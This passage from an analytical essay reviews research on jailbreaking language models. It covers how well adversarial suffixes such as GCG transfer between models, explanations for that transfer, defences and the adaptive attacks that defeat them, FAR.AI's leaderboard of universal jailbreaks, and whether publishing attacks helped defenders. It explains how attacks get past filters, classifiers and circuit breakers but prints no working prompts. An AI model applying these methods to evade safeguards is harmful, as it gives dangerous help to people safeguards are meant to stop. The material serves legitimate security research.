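The success rate for the same kind of suffix on the same model went from 27% to 87% when the requests changed, so a single figure for "GCG on GPT-4" means very little. These rates also count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a rule that Tan and colleagues found counts far too many replies. When Lin and colleagues had another language model rate the harm in the replies from 1 to 5, the averages for the suffixes were only 1.5 to 2.3, so many of the "successes" can't have contained much that was harmful.

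Readable prompts did better in three of the four columns. The gap looks wider under a stricter rule that also required GPT-4 to judge the reply harmful. Under that rule, a program that generates GCG-style suffixes succeeded on 12.0% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4, while four methods that produce more readable text scored between 17.7% and 63.6%. Lin and colleagues took most of these figures from the papers that introduced the methods, so the tests weren't identical. Still, the success of a readable jailbreak on many commercial models, such as the harmful poems that Bisconti and colleagues tried on 25 of them, isn't evidence that computed suffixes work on those models.

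More recent rates come from Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, a paper that proposes a defence. To see how undefended models behave, they computed suffixes on three open-weight models with an attack designed for transfer. They then sent them to three commercial models, with GPT-4o as the judge. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the success rate on the model where they computed the suffixes. All figures are percentages:

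| Suffixes computed on | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 Mini | The same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22 | 5 | 4 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 14 | 11 | 38 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 81 |

Averaged over the three commercial models, the best source gave 15% and the worst 2%. The same suffixes didn't do much better on four other open-weight models, where the averages were 10%, 21% and 16%. Much of that success came from one especially weak target, Yi-1.5-9B. The benchmark had only 100 requests, so a difference between 4% and 5% is not meaningful, but one between 2% and 14% is unlikely to be chance.

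These rates are well below the roughly one in three that a single suffix achieved on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Companies may have made their models more robust, but the requests, the judge and the source models also changed, which could explain some or all of the drop. The figures are also weak evidence about the most capable models on sale in late 2026, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini are small, fast models that their makers have since superseded. The rate on the newest models could be lower, because Tan and colleagues had little success with GCG even on a downloaded OpenAI model. But the agents in *Claudini* have since found stronger search methods, which could raise it.

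### The model and the product around it

A company that offers a chat page may screen a user's request before the language model receives it and screen the reply before the user sees it. A business that pays for programming access, usually called an API, may get the same model with fewer filters or none.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a filter of this kind on Claude's chat page. It stopped some requests before the model produced anything, and the API didn't have it. They suggested that the filter might have lowered their success on Claude, but it probably doesn't explain the 2.1%. They report fixing the randomness of Claude's replies, which is normally possible only through the API, so the figure most likely came from there.

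A suffix can have a low success rate on a product because a filter catches it or because the model itself resists it. Suppose a suffix works on 20% of requests to a bare model, and a filter catches nine out of ten of the successful attempts. The product's rate is then 2%. Another product could have the same rate with no filter because its model resists the suffix. If the first company's API lacks the filter, its API customers might face ten times the risk of its chat users, while the second company's customers would all face the same risk. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of product they are testing, as Schwinn and colleagues complained.

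Du and colleagues also used APIs. Most published figures therefore come from tests of a model alone, or of a model with whatever filters its API includes. They may be too high for the chat product, especially for computed suffixes, which often look so unlike ordinary writing that a filter could easily detect them.

### Whether Vicuna's training explains the 2023 result

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, a technique called distillation. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues thought this might be why their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. If they were right, the low success rate on Claude 2 may only mean that nobody had computed suffixes on a good imitation of it.

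Their own results give this explanation mixed support. Suffixes found using Vicuna alone worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and 31.7% to PaLM 2. If Vicuna's resemblance to GPT-3.5 were the main cause, these suffixes should have worked noticeably better on GPT-3.5, and they didn't. Neither comparison is perfect, because PaLM 2 had eight chances per prompt and GPT-4 came from the same company as GPT-3.5. The success rate was much higher on GPT-3.5 than on the other two only with the suffix found using Guanaco as well as Vicuna, and when the team tried several suffixes.

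The team also computed suffixes on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs. These suffixes worked better on commercial models than those from the other source models. This would support the explanation only if the improvement were largest on Claude, and the paper gives only an average over several targets.

The newer figures count against this explanation more directly. In Du and colleagues' test, suffixes from a later version of Vicuna worked on 2% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while suffixes from Llama-3-8B, which has no comparable connection to ChatGPT, worked on 14%. This suggests that distillation isn't enough to make suffixes transfer. It doesn't refute the original explanation, because OpenAI may have strengthened GPT-3.5 against Vicuna suffixes in particular after the publicity of 2023.

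### Whether similar models share weaknesses

A broader explanation is that a jailbreak transfers when two models represent text in similar ways, whatever the reason for the similarity. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. For every prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in that model. A model might place "write a poem about a cat" near other requests for poems, or near other questions about pets. Two models are similar on this measure if they mostly agree about which prompts are neighbours:

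similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

The measure runs from 0 to 1, and different models rarely scored above 0.5. Angell and colleagues then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, collecting ten replies to each. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten replies, and used the highest of the ten scores to decide whether it had succeeded. For each pair of models, they measured how well strength on one predicted success on the other.

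Strength was a good predictor for every pair of highly similar models and sometimes for dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Predicting which jailbreaks transfer is different from predicting how many do. If 1,000 jailbreaks work on one model and only the ten strongest also work on another, then strength on the first model perfectly predicts which ones work on the second, even though 99% of the jailbreaks fail there.

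The target's own resistance probably decides how many suffixes get through, and its similarity to the source model may help decide which ones. This may explain why suffixes that Lin and colleagues found on the 7B version of Llama 2 worked on just 1.4% of AdvBench requests to the 13B version, which Meta had trained in much the same way. The same suffixes worked on 92.3% of requests to Vicuna-13B, which has weak safety tuning and gives in to many attacks, and 96.1% to a model from the French company Mistral. Without this explanation, the results would look like strong evidence against the idea that similarity matters.

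Angell and colleagues also came closer than anyone yet to testing the distillation hypothesis. In each of three pairs of open-weight models from different families, they trained one model on the other's replies to harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, this raised the models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then transferred better to the model it had imitated, and so did newly computed GCG suffixes. They also trained the imitating model on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety tuning, but never on the other model's replies to such requests.

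This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves and saw transfer improve. It shows that distillation can help suffixes transfer, at least between small open models, but not that similarity was the reason. Transfer didn't rise and level off in step with the similarity score, a mismatch Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. Training on another model's replies also changes many things at once, including the model's style and how it agrees to requests. All the targets were open-weight models, so the size of the effect on commercial models is unknown.

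### The refusal direction

A third explanation concerns how a model represents refusal. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations for harmful requests with its activations for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction:

v = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Adding the direction v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, 2025) uses this direction to study which suffixes transfer.

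Suppose, for illustration, that activations contained only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). Then v = (3, 0). Ball and colleagues calculate a request's *refusal connectivity* by multiplying each number in its activations by the matching number in v and adding the results. For a request with activations (4, 1), this gives 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 12. If adding a suffix moves the activations to (2, 3), the refusal connectivity falls to 6. The *suffix push* is the size of that drop, 12 − 6 = 6. The *orthogonal shift* is how far the activations move at right angles to v, which here is 2, because the second number rises from 1 to 3.

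For each of four open-weight models, the researchers computed 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then paired every suffix with the 99 questions it wasn't computed for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time in a check.

The next table shows how strongly each measure was associated with success when Ball and colleagues considered all three together. The figures are changes in the logarithm of the odds when a measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation:

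| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A value of 3.61 means the odds of success were about 37 times higher, enough to turn a 1% chance into about 27%. A value of 1.06 means they were about three times higher. So the suffixes that worked on new questions were mostly the ones that pushed the model furthest from refusal. Questions that activated refusal strongly to begin with were harder to jailbreak, most clearly on Vicuna. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and whether it helped or hurt the attack depended on the model.

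A suffix computed for one question was slightly more likely to work on another question with a similar meaning, but similarity of meaning accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on any of the four models. The three measures in the table, with their interactions, accounted for 69% on Qwen and 19% on Llama 3.2.

The suffix push partly describes success instead of explaining it, since any suffix that stops a model refusing would be expected to leave it in a less refusing state. Ball and colleagues therefore also tested the effects of changing the search and the questions. When they altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, the best setting raised success across questions from 1.4% to 2.1%, while some other settings lowered it. Rewording questions to activate refusal more or less strongly had the expected effect, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18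 on Llama 3.2. These experiments support a modest causal role for the refusal direction.

The test of transfer between models used 9,900 pairs in each direction between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with about four times higher odds of transfer. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, too few suffixes worked for any measure to reach statistical significance.

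Du and colleagues' figures have the same pattern. Llama-3-8B was the hardest of their three source models to attack, and its suffixes had the highest average rate on other models. Perhaps a suffix strong enough to get past strong safety tuning is also strong enough to work on other models. That would also help explain why Vicuna, a weakly defended model, was a poor source in 2026, but not why it was such a good one in 2023.

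### When suffixes lose their effect

The explanations so far suggest that jailbreaks exploit something many models share. Lin and colleagues think that suffixes also depend on peculiarities of the model they were found on, and that this is why they often fail on other models.

They removed the words of an attack one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's estimate of the user's intent. In one example from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect, while the two most incriminating words in the request accounted for only 7% and 8%. On the 13B version, the suffix's share fell to 35%, the share of those two words roughly doubled, and the model refused. The readable PAIR prompt's share also fell, from 67% to 43%.

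Even on the original model, swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share from 63% to 40%. A suffix that works only in one exact order seems to rely on fine details of how that model responds, which another model may not share. Across AdvBench, the difference between source and target was about 40% larger for GCG suffixes than for PAIR prompts, which is consistent with suffixes transferring less well. Zou and colleagues had also seen signs in their searches that a suffix could overfit the models it was computed on.

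In their 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Nicholas Meade, Arkil Patel and Siva Reddy made the same objection to the 2023 claims. Angell and colleagues think transfer reflects something fundamental about language models, but they cite this paper when they concede that transfer is inconsistent and unpredictable, especially to models with heavy safety tuning.

These findings are compatible with the existence of a refusal direction. A suffix might push one model far from refusal because of details peculiar to that model, but barely affect another. The search scores a suffix only by how well it works on the models used in the search, so it doesn't favor suffixes that exploit a weakness those models share with a commercial product.

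### An experiment that would settle the question

In 2023 Zou and colleagues proposed distilling models from Claude and GPT-4 to see whether this made attacks on the originals more successful. Angell and colleagues have done something similar with open models. A decisive test would use current commercial models and need the help of the companies that run them.

Suppose companies A and B both agree to take part in an experiment. Researchers make three versions of one open-weight model. They train the first on A's replies to harmless questions, the second on B's, and the third on the same number of replies written by people. They then compute the same number of new adversarial suffixes on each version and try them all on both companies' models.

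If the suffixes from A's imitation work on 20% of requests to A and 5% to B, the suffixes from B's imitation do the reverse, and those from the third version work on 5% of requests to each, then distillation has a large effect. In that case, a low success rate for an attack that didn't use distillation is weak evidence that a model is safe. If both imitations produce suffixes that work equally well on A and B, and better than the third version's, then training on commercial replies helps for some more general reason. If all three versions do equally well, distillation probably doesn't matter for models like these.

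The companies could also measure how similar each version was to their own model and how far each suffix pushed that model from refusal. Outsiders can't do this without the weights. If the rates correlated with one of those measures no matter which company's replies the researchers had used, that would favour the corresponding explanation.

To measure the danger to customers, the researchers would also have to send the same requests with no suffix and with random strings, and have people check the judge's decisions. They would have to report how often a single suffix succeeds separately from how often at least one of several does. They would also need to run every test both on the model alone and on the product with its filters on. Only the companies can turn off the filters and promise not to change the model during the tests.

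## Whether published attacks have produced better defences

Researchers began proposing defences against GCG within weeks of its release, as supporters of publication had hoped. Several stopped the original attack but failed against attackers who knew how the defence worked. Some companies' products have since become much harder to jailbreak, but published attacks can't be the whole explanation, because other companies could read the same papers and still sell products that simple attacks defeat.

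### Filtering out gibberish

GCG suffixes rarely look like ordinary writing, so one early idea was to block text that looks too strange. A perplexity filter runs the user's message through a language model, notes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and calculates

perplexity = exp(−(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pn) / n)

where p1 to pn are those probabilities. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 0.001, it would be 1,000. The filter blocks any message above a chosen threshold.

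In August 2023 Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas reported that prompts with GCG suffixes had extremely high perplexity. But some harmless prompts scored high too, so a simple threshold would have blocked too many ordinary users. They got better results by training a small classifier on perplexity and message length.

The filter works only if successful suffixes are gibberish. GCG's suffixes are gibberish only because its loss function doesn't reward readable text, and an adaptive attacker can change the loss function so that it does.

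### A vote among altered copies

Changing a few characters in a computed suffix can often stop it from working, while a model can usually still understand a person's question that contains a few typos. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in October 2023, uses this difference. It makes several copies of the user's message, randomly changes some characters in each, sends every copy to the model and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

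Suppose a suffix always works when nobody alters it, but the model refuses each altered copy with probability 0.8. With ten copies, the probability of exactly k refusals is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of ten. This gives 0.088 for six refusals, 0.201 for seven, 0.302 for eight, 0.268 for nine and 0.107 for ten. These add up to about 0.97, so at least six copies lead to a refusal about 97% of the time. The vote turns a fairly reliable refusal into a very reliable one.

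The vote can also help the attacker. If the model refuses each altered copy with a probability of only 0.3, at least six of ten copies are refused only about 5% of the time, so a single copy would be safer. SmoothLLM assumes that small changes break the attack, but an adaptive attacker can design suffixes that survive them. Robey and colleagues reported that their defence cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on several models, but they measured this on suffixes that had not been designed to survive the changes.

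### Classifiers on requests and replies

A company can also train a separate classifier to recognize harmful text and run it on the user's request, the chatbot's reply or both. An advantage of checking the reply is that the classifier only has to detect whether the text is harmful, however the attacker got the chatbot to produce it.

Du and colleagues compared several of these defences on three open-weight models. They used GCG, an evolutionary method called AutoDAN that writes more readable prompts, and a random search called JSAA. Llama Guard is a classifier from Meta, and WildGuard is a later one from the Allen Institute for AI. Both checked only the request in the results below. The success rates are percentages averaged over the three models, and the last column gives the average delay that each defence added:

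| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | JSAA | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 46 | 85 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 5 | 46 | 85 | 0.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 4 | 38 | 51 | 38.8 |
| Llama Guard | 12 | 31 | 40 | 0.4 |
| WildGuard | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |

The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes but had no effect on the other two attacks. SmoothLLM also did best against GCG, but it made users wait 39 seconds longer for an answer, which few would accept. WildGuard stopped nearly everything. However, the table doesn't measure how many harmless requests each defence refused, so a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score. Nobody had designed these attacks specifically to beat WildGuard, either.

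A classifier is a neural network, so it can have the same kind of weakness as the chatbot it protects. Kolter's team had used GCG to fool a safety classifier from Meta on the day of its release. A classifier works only if it can recognise harmful text, and an adaptive attacker can alter the text to prevent that.

Anthropic reported better results in early 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers. It wrote rules about which content to allow and trained the classifiers on examples that a language model generated from those rules. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest soon afterwards, one participant still found a universal jailbreak.

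Companies now combine several layers of defence. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors the internal activations of its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the model writes. If the activations suggest a harmful answer, the system pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also flags messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's policy. On deliberately difficult test cases, this second system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

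If three layers of defence each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the same disguises work on all three, 20% still get past. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

### Training against the attack

Filters leave the model itself vulnerable. To reduce that vulnerability, a developer can use adversarial training, which means computing suffixes during training and teaching the model to refuse requests that contain them. This is difficult with GCG because each search is slow and suffixes soon stop being useful examples as the model changes.

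"HarmBench", published in February 2024, introduced R2D2, an adversarial training method that keeps a pool of suffixes and updates them throughout training instead of starting each search again. GCG succeeded several times less often against the resulting 7B model than against Llama 2. The method helped much less against readable jailbreaks written by another language model. Adversarial training of this kind relies on later attacks resembling the ones used in training.

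Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024, don't depend on a particular attack. The researchers recorded a model's activations while it produced harmful text, then trained it so that its activations in the same situations pointed in an unrelated direction, while its activations on harmless text stayed the same. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer, but it then produces nonsense. This could happen however the attacker got the answer started, and the researchers reported large drops in the success rates of GCG and of many attacks that the training hadn't used.

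Circuit-breaker training disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers, on the assumption that a model can't produce those answers without them. A month after the method was published, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reported a 100% success rate against the published circuit-breaker models, using a stronger attack that required access to the weights. An attacker couldn't use it directly on a closed product, but it showed that the models could still produce the harmful answers.

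### Tests by attackers who know the defence

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks tailored to each defence broke most of the twelve published defences they tested, including several whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. The same thing had happened to defences for image classifiers in 2018.

A defence that fails against a tailored attack can still be useful. A perplexity filter stops people who copy a gibberish string from a website, who probably outnumber those who can design a new attack. A company can reasonably keep such a filter as long as it doesn't rely on the filter to stop skilled attackers.

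### Traps for the search

Du and colleagues proposed TrapSuffix, a defence designed to make the search for adversarial suffixes fail. The defender secretly chooses 100 trap suffixes and gives the model a little extra training. Afterwards, strings containing a trap have a slightly lower loss than similar strings without one, and the gradient favours the trap tokens. The attacker's search should then drift towards strings that look promising but don't work.

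The developer could make "moon" a trap in the toy vocabulary of six tokens. The search starts from "dog tea tea", with a loss of 3.00, and moves to "dog moon tea", with a loss of 2.70. Every further swap raises the loss. GCG may make one of those swaps anyway, but the gradient then points it back towards "moon". The model still gives "purr" a probability of only about 0.07.

The training also makes the model give a harmless reply without a refusal when a trap is present. Some attack programs stop as soon as the refusal phrases disappear, so these replies make them stop before the attack has worked. Against the trained models, between 96% and 100% of AutoDAN's apparent successes were harmless replies. If an attack succeeds, its suffix may contain trap tokens that the defender can recognize.

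The paper's summary gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but its detailed results give 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%. The tests covered five attacks on three models with 100 requests each, or 1,500 attempts, of which 124 produced a harmful answer. The 1% figure leaves out 109 of the 124, which Du and colleagues could trace because the suffix contained a recognizable trap. With those included, the success rate was about 8%, compared with 53% without the defence.

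The tracing rate of 87.9% depends heavily on one attack, which was designed for transfer. It produced 91 of the successful jailbreaks, all of them traceable. Du and colleagues traced only 18 of the 33 produced by the other four attacks. Their tracing threshold also guarantees only that about 80% of ordinary prompts will fall below it. If many of the remaining 20% contain a trap token by chance, a company would have to investigate a lot of innocent users.

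Du and colleagues did test attackers who knew about the defence. One version of GCG had access to every trap and avoided them all, but it succeeded on none of 25 requests. Much longer searches failed too. But in another test with 25 requests, GCG succeeded on only four even without the defence, so a result of zero could partly be luck. All the adaptive tests used GCG on a single 7B model. The researchers acknowledge that attacks that don't search step by step are outside the defence's scope.

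TrapSuffix also somewhat reduced ordinary performance. Vicuna's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, although the other two models lost less than two points. Someone who has downloaded a trained model can train it again to remove the traps. Suffixes computed on the trained models still transferred to commercial products at rates of 4% to 11%.

### Useless answers

Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, try to make a successful jailbreak less useful. They wrote 5,000 "honeypots", misleading or nonsensical answers to harmful requests, and trained models to prefer these to real answers if the safeguards fail. In their example, a user asks how to write hate mail to a public figure, and the chatbot recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays.

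By contrast, once a jailbreak has worked on an ordinary model, the model is more likely to write a genuinely harmful answer than a poor one. The honeypot training adds a term to the loss that slightly favours the poor answer, and developers can combine the training with other defences such as circuit breakers.

Most automated searches score the opening words of the model's reply or use another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful. The hate-mail answer begins with enthusiastic agreement, and four automated judges classified it as harmful, but a human did not. An attacker who relies on such judges would count nonsense as a success.

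Pandey and colleagues tested the method on three models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. On Qwen 3 8B, it made attacks succeed slightly less often, and people who read the answers found them less usable. The method works best on attackers who can't recognize a bad answer. Anyone can see that the stamps are a joke, but a beginner asking about chemistry might not notice a wrong quantity. An expert could reject the decoy and keep trying, since the training makes accurate answers less likely but doesn't remove them.

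### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The defences above come mostly from research on small open-weight models. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, has tested commercial models under the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 67 jailbreak techniques, nearly all from published papers, public code and online forums. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding a request. The team combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

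Timm and colleagues then tried the attacks on requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of another 24. They tried the attacks that passed both rounds on the full set of 72 requests, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them. This standard is stricter than that of many papers, which count single successes.

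| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. An expert's choices mattered a great deal. On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the expert attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

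The automated judges may have undercounted successful jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, they missed about 24% of successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. Timm and colleagues looked for specific, relevant detail in the answers but didn't check whether it was correct. Some of the answers could therefore have been useless in practice, though probably not enough to explain a difference between 448 and 0.

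Hardly any of this is direct evidence about computed suffixes. Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and every other method that searches repeatedly against a target, because running them for every combination would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. So the leaderboard shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a large set of known attacks, but not how well they resist a suffix search.

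### Why a failed search doesn't prove immunity

FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If one combination in 330 worked on Claude Fable 5, there would be roughly 300,000 working combinations, but a random search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. For the same reason, the $14,200 cost is a lower limit. An attacker would have to spend roughly that much if the model were only just strong enough to survive the search.

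The UK AI Security Institute had more success against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, published a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to that point, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

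Both results can be right. The institute's testers could see the monitoring model's reasoning, its exact policy and the classifiers' decisions as they happened, all of which would be hidden from a real attacker. They could also change their approach after each attempt, whereas FAR.AI sent fixed messages. Results differed in the same way for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in it, but the institute had developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A buyer can reasonably prefer a model that passed FAR.AI's tests to one that failed them, while still assuming that skilled testers can break both.

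### How much publication contributed

Publication clearly helped research on defences. Researchers used GCG to build or test the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and R2D2, and they could do so soon after July 2023 because the method was public. Published attacks also exposed the weaknesses of those defences. Researchers have found many ideas that fail and fewer defences that hold up on their own.

There is less evidence that publication improved commercial products. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked widely shared jailbreaks, so they reworded the underlying ideas instead of copying public prompts verbatim. Hundreds of the reworded prompts worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the companies had blocked the originals, publication had led them to block particular strings without fixing the general weakness.

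OpenAI's testing suggests a stronger connection. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 processors searching for universal jailbreaks, using optimization among other methods. The best jailbreak it found hardly affected the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbroken model solved 10.0% with the early safeguards on and 0% after further fixes.

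Supporters of publication had this kind of use in mind. OpenAI doesn't credit any particular published method, though, and could have developed its own. The 0% figure also applies only to the jailbreak OpenAI had already found.

The companies had other reasons to improve their defences. Handwritten jailbreaks were a problem before GCG, and Claude's chat page already seemed to have a filter in 2023. Successful jailbreaks became more dangerous as models became more capable in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on the leaderboard to more than a year of work on such layers.

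Differences between companies also suggest that publication isn't enough to improve defences. All four could read the same papers and forums, yet the two weaker companies didn't improve along with the others. FAR.AI argued in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. But random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on the earlier Grok 4.3, and the newer model improved clearly only in biology.

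Davies found a similar difference between topics. Jailbreaking models for biological misuse took his team about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Most public jailbreak techniques aren't specific to biology, so the difference probably reflects where companies had invested in safeguards. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, as capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

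Gleave was pessimistic about defences until recently. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he has become more hopeful because models now reason before answering and companies can monitor both that reasoning and the models' internal states. Developers wanted reasoning models mainly because they solve harder problems, so at least part of the improvement probably came from work that had little to do with jailbreaks.

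Companies can also learn about attacks through private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and OpenAI fixed the ones that the UK institute and private testers had reported confidentially. Publication deserves credit for a fix only if it did something that a private report wouldn't have done, such as alerting a company that nobody had contacted or embarrassing one that had ignored a report.

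An experiment could separate these effects. Suppose researchers find thirty similar attack methods that get chatbots to discuss a harmless topic they normally refuse, such as cats. They choose ten at random to publish, report another ten privately to the companies, and tell nobody about the rest. Six months later they use every method to compute new inputs and test them. If each group began with an average success rate of 40%, the results might be:

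| What the researchers did | Success rate after six months |
|---|---|
| Told nobody | 30% |
| Reported the methods privately | 15% |
| Published the methods | 10% |

In this example, general improvements cut the rate by 10 points, private reports would have cut it by another 15, and publication cut it by only 5 more than private reports would have. If the private group had stayed near 30%, publication would account for most of the improvement beyond the first 10 points. The researchers would have to allow for defences against published methods that also stopped secret ones, since these would make publication look less useful than it was.

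Companies could provide weaker evidence with less effort by publishing a dated record of each change to their safeguards and what prompted it. FAR.AI plans to rerun its tests as new models come out. Researchers could compare those results with the dates when each technique became public to see whether resistance usually improves soon after publication, and whether it improves at every company or only at those already investing in defence.

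## How much published methods add to what attackers can already do

A criminal who gets a harmful answer by using a published attack might have got the same answer without it. Estimating how much harm publication added therefore requires estimating what the criminal would otherwise have done. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to do this for the release of open-weight models, and the same approach applies to papers that describe attacks.

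### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose 150 people use a newly published search method to get help that chatbots normally refuse to give, and 120 of them were already getting that help some other way. The method has given help to 30 new people. Counting all 150 people would overstate its effect fivefold, unless the other 120 now get much better answers than before.

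Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then describes how much of this harm already happens without the release and what defences already exist. Next, she looks for evidence that the release adds to the harm, considers how easily people could defend against any increase, and states her assumptions and uncertainties.

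Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. For example, some researchers had worried that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. The team also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person.

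How much attack papers add probably also depends on the kind of harm. A low marginal risk doesn't settle whether to publish, because the framework leaves out the benefits of a release and any harm nobody has thought of yet.

### Ways around a refusal

The people who matter here want something that a language model could help with and would normally refuse. They have three main options:

| Option | What the attacker needs | Models it works on | What the developer can do |
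|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or edit a model to remove its refusals | The weights and some skill, or a copy that someone else has altered | Open-weight models | Nothing about copies people have already downloaded |
| Write a jailbreak by hand | Patience, or a prompt that someone else wrote | Potentially any model | On its own service, block the prompt, retrain the model or close the account |
| Compute a suffix | An open-weight model, hardware and search code | The downloaded model, and others if the suffix transfers | On its own service, the same as for handwritten jailbreaks |

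Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to comply with requests the developer trained it to refuse. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer normally can't see what people do with a downloaded model and can't take it back. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Most attackers don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, said, "Every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it."

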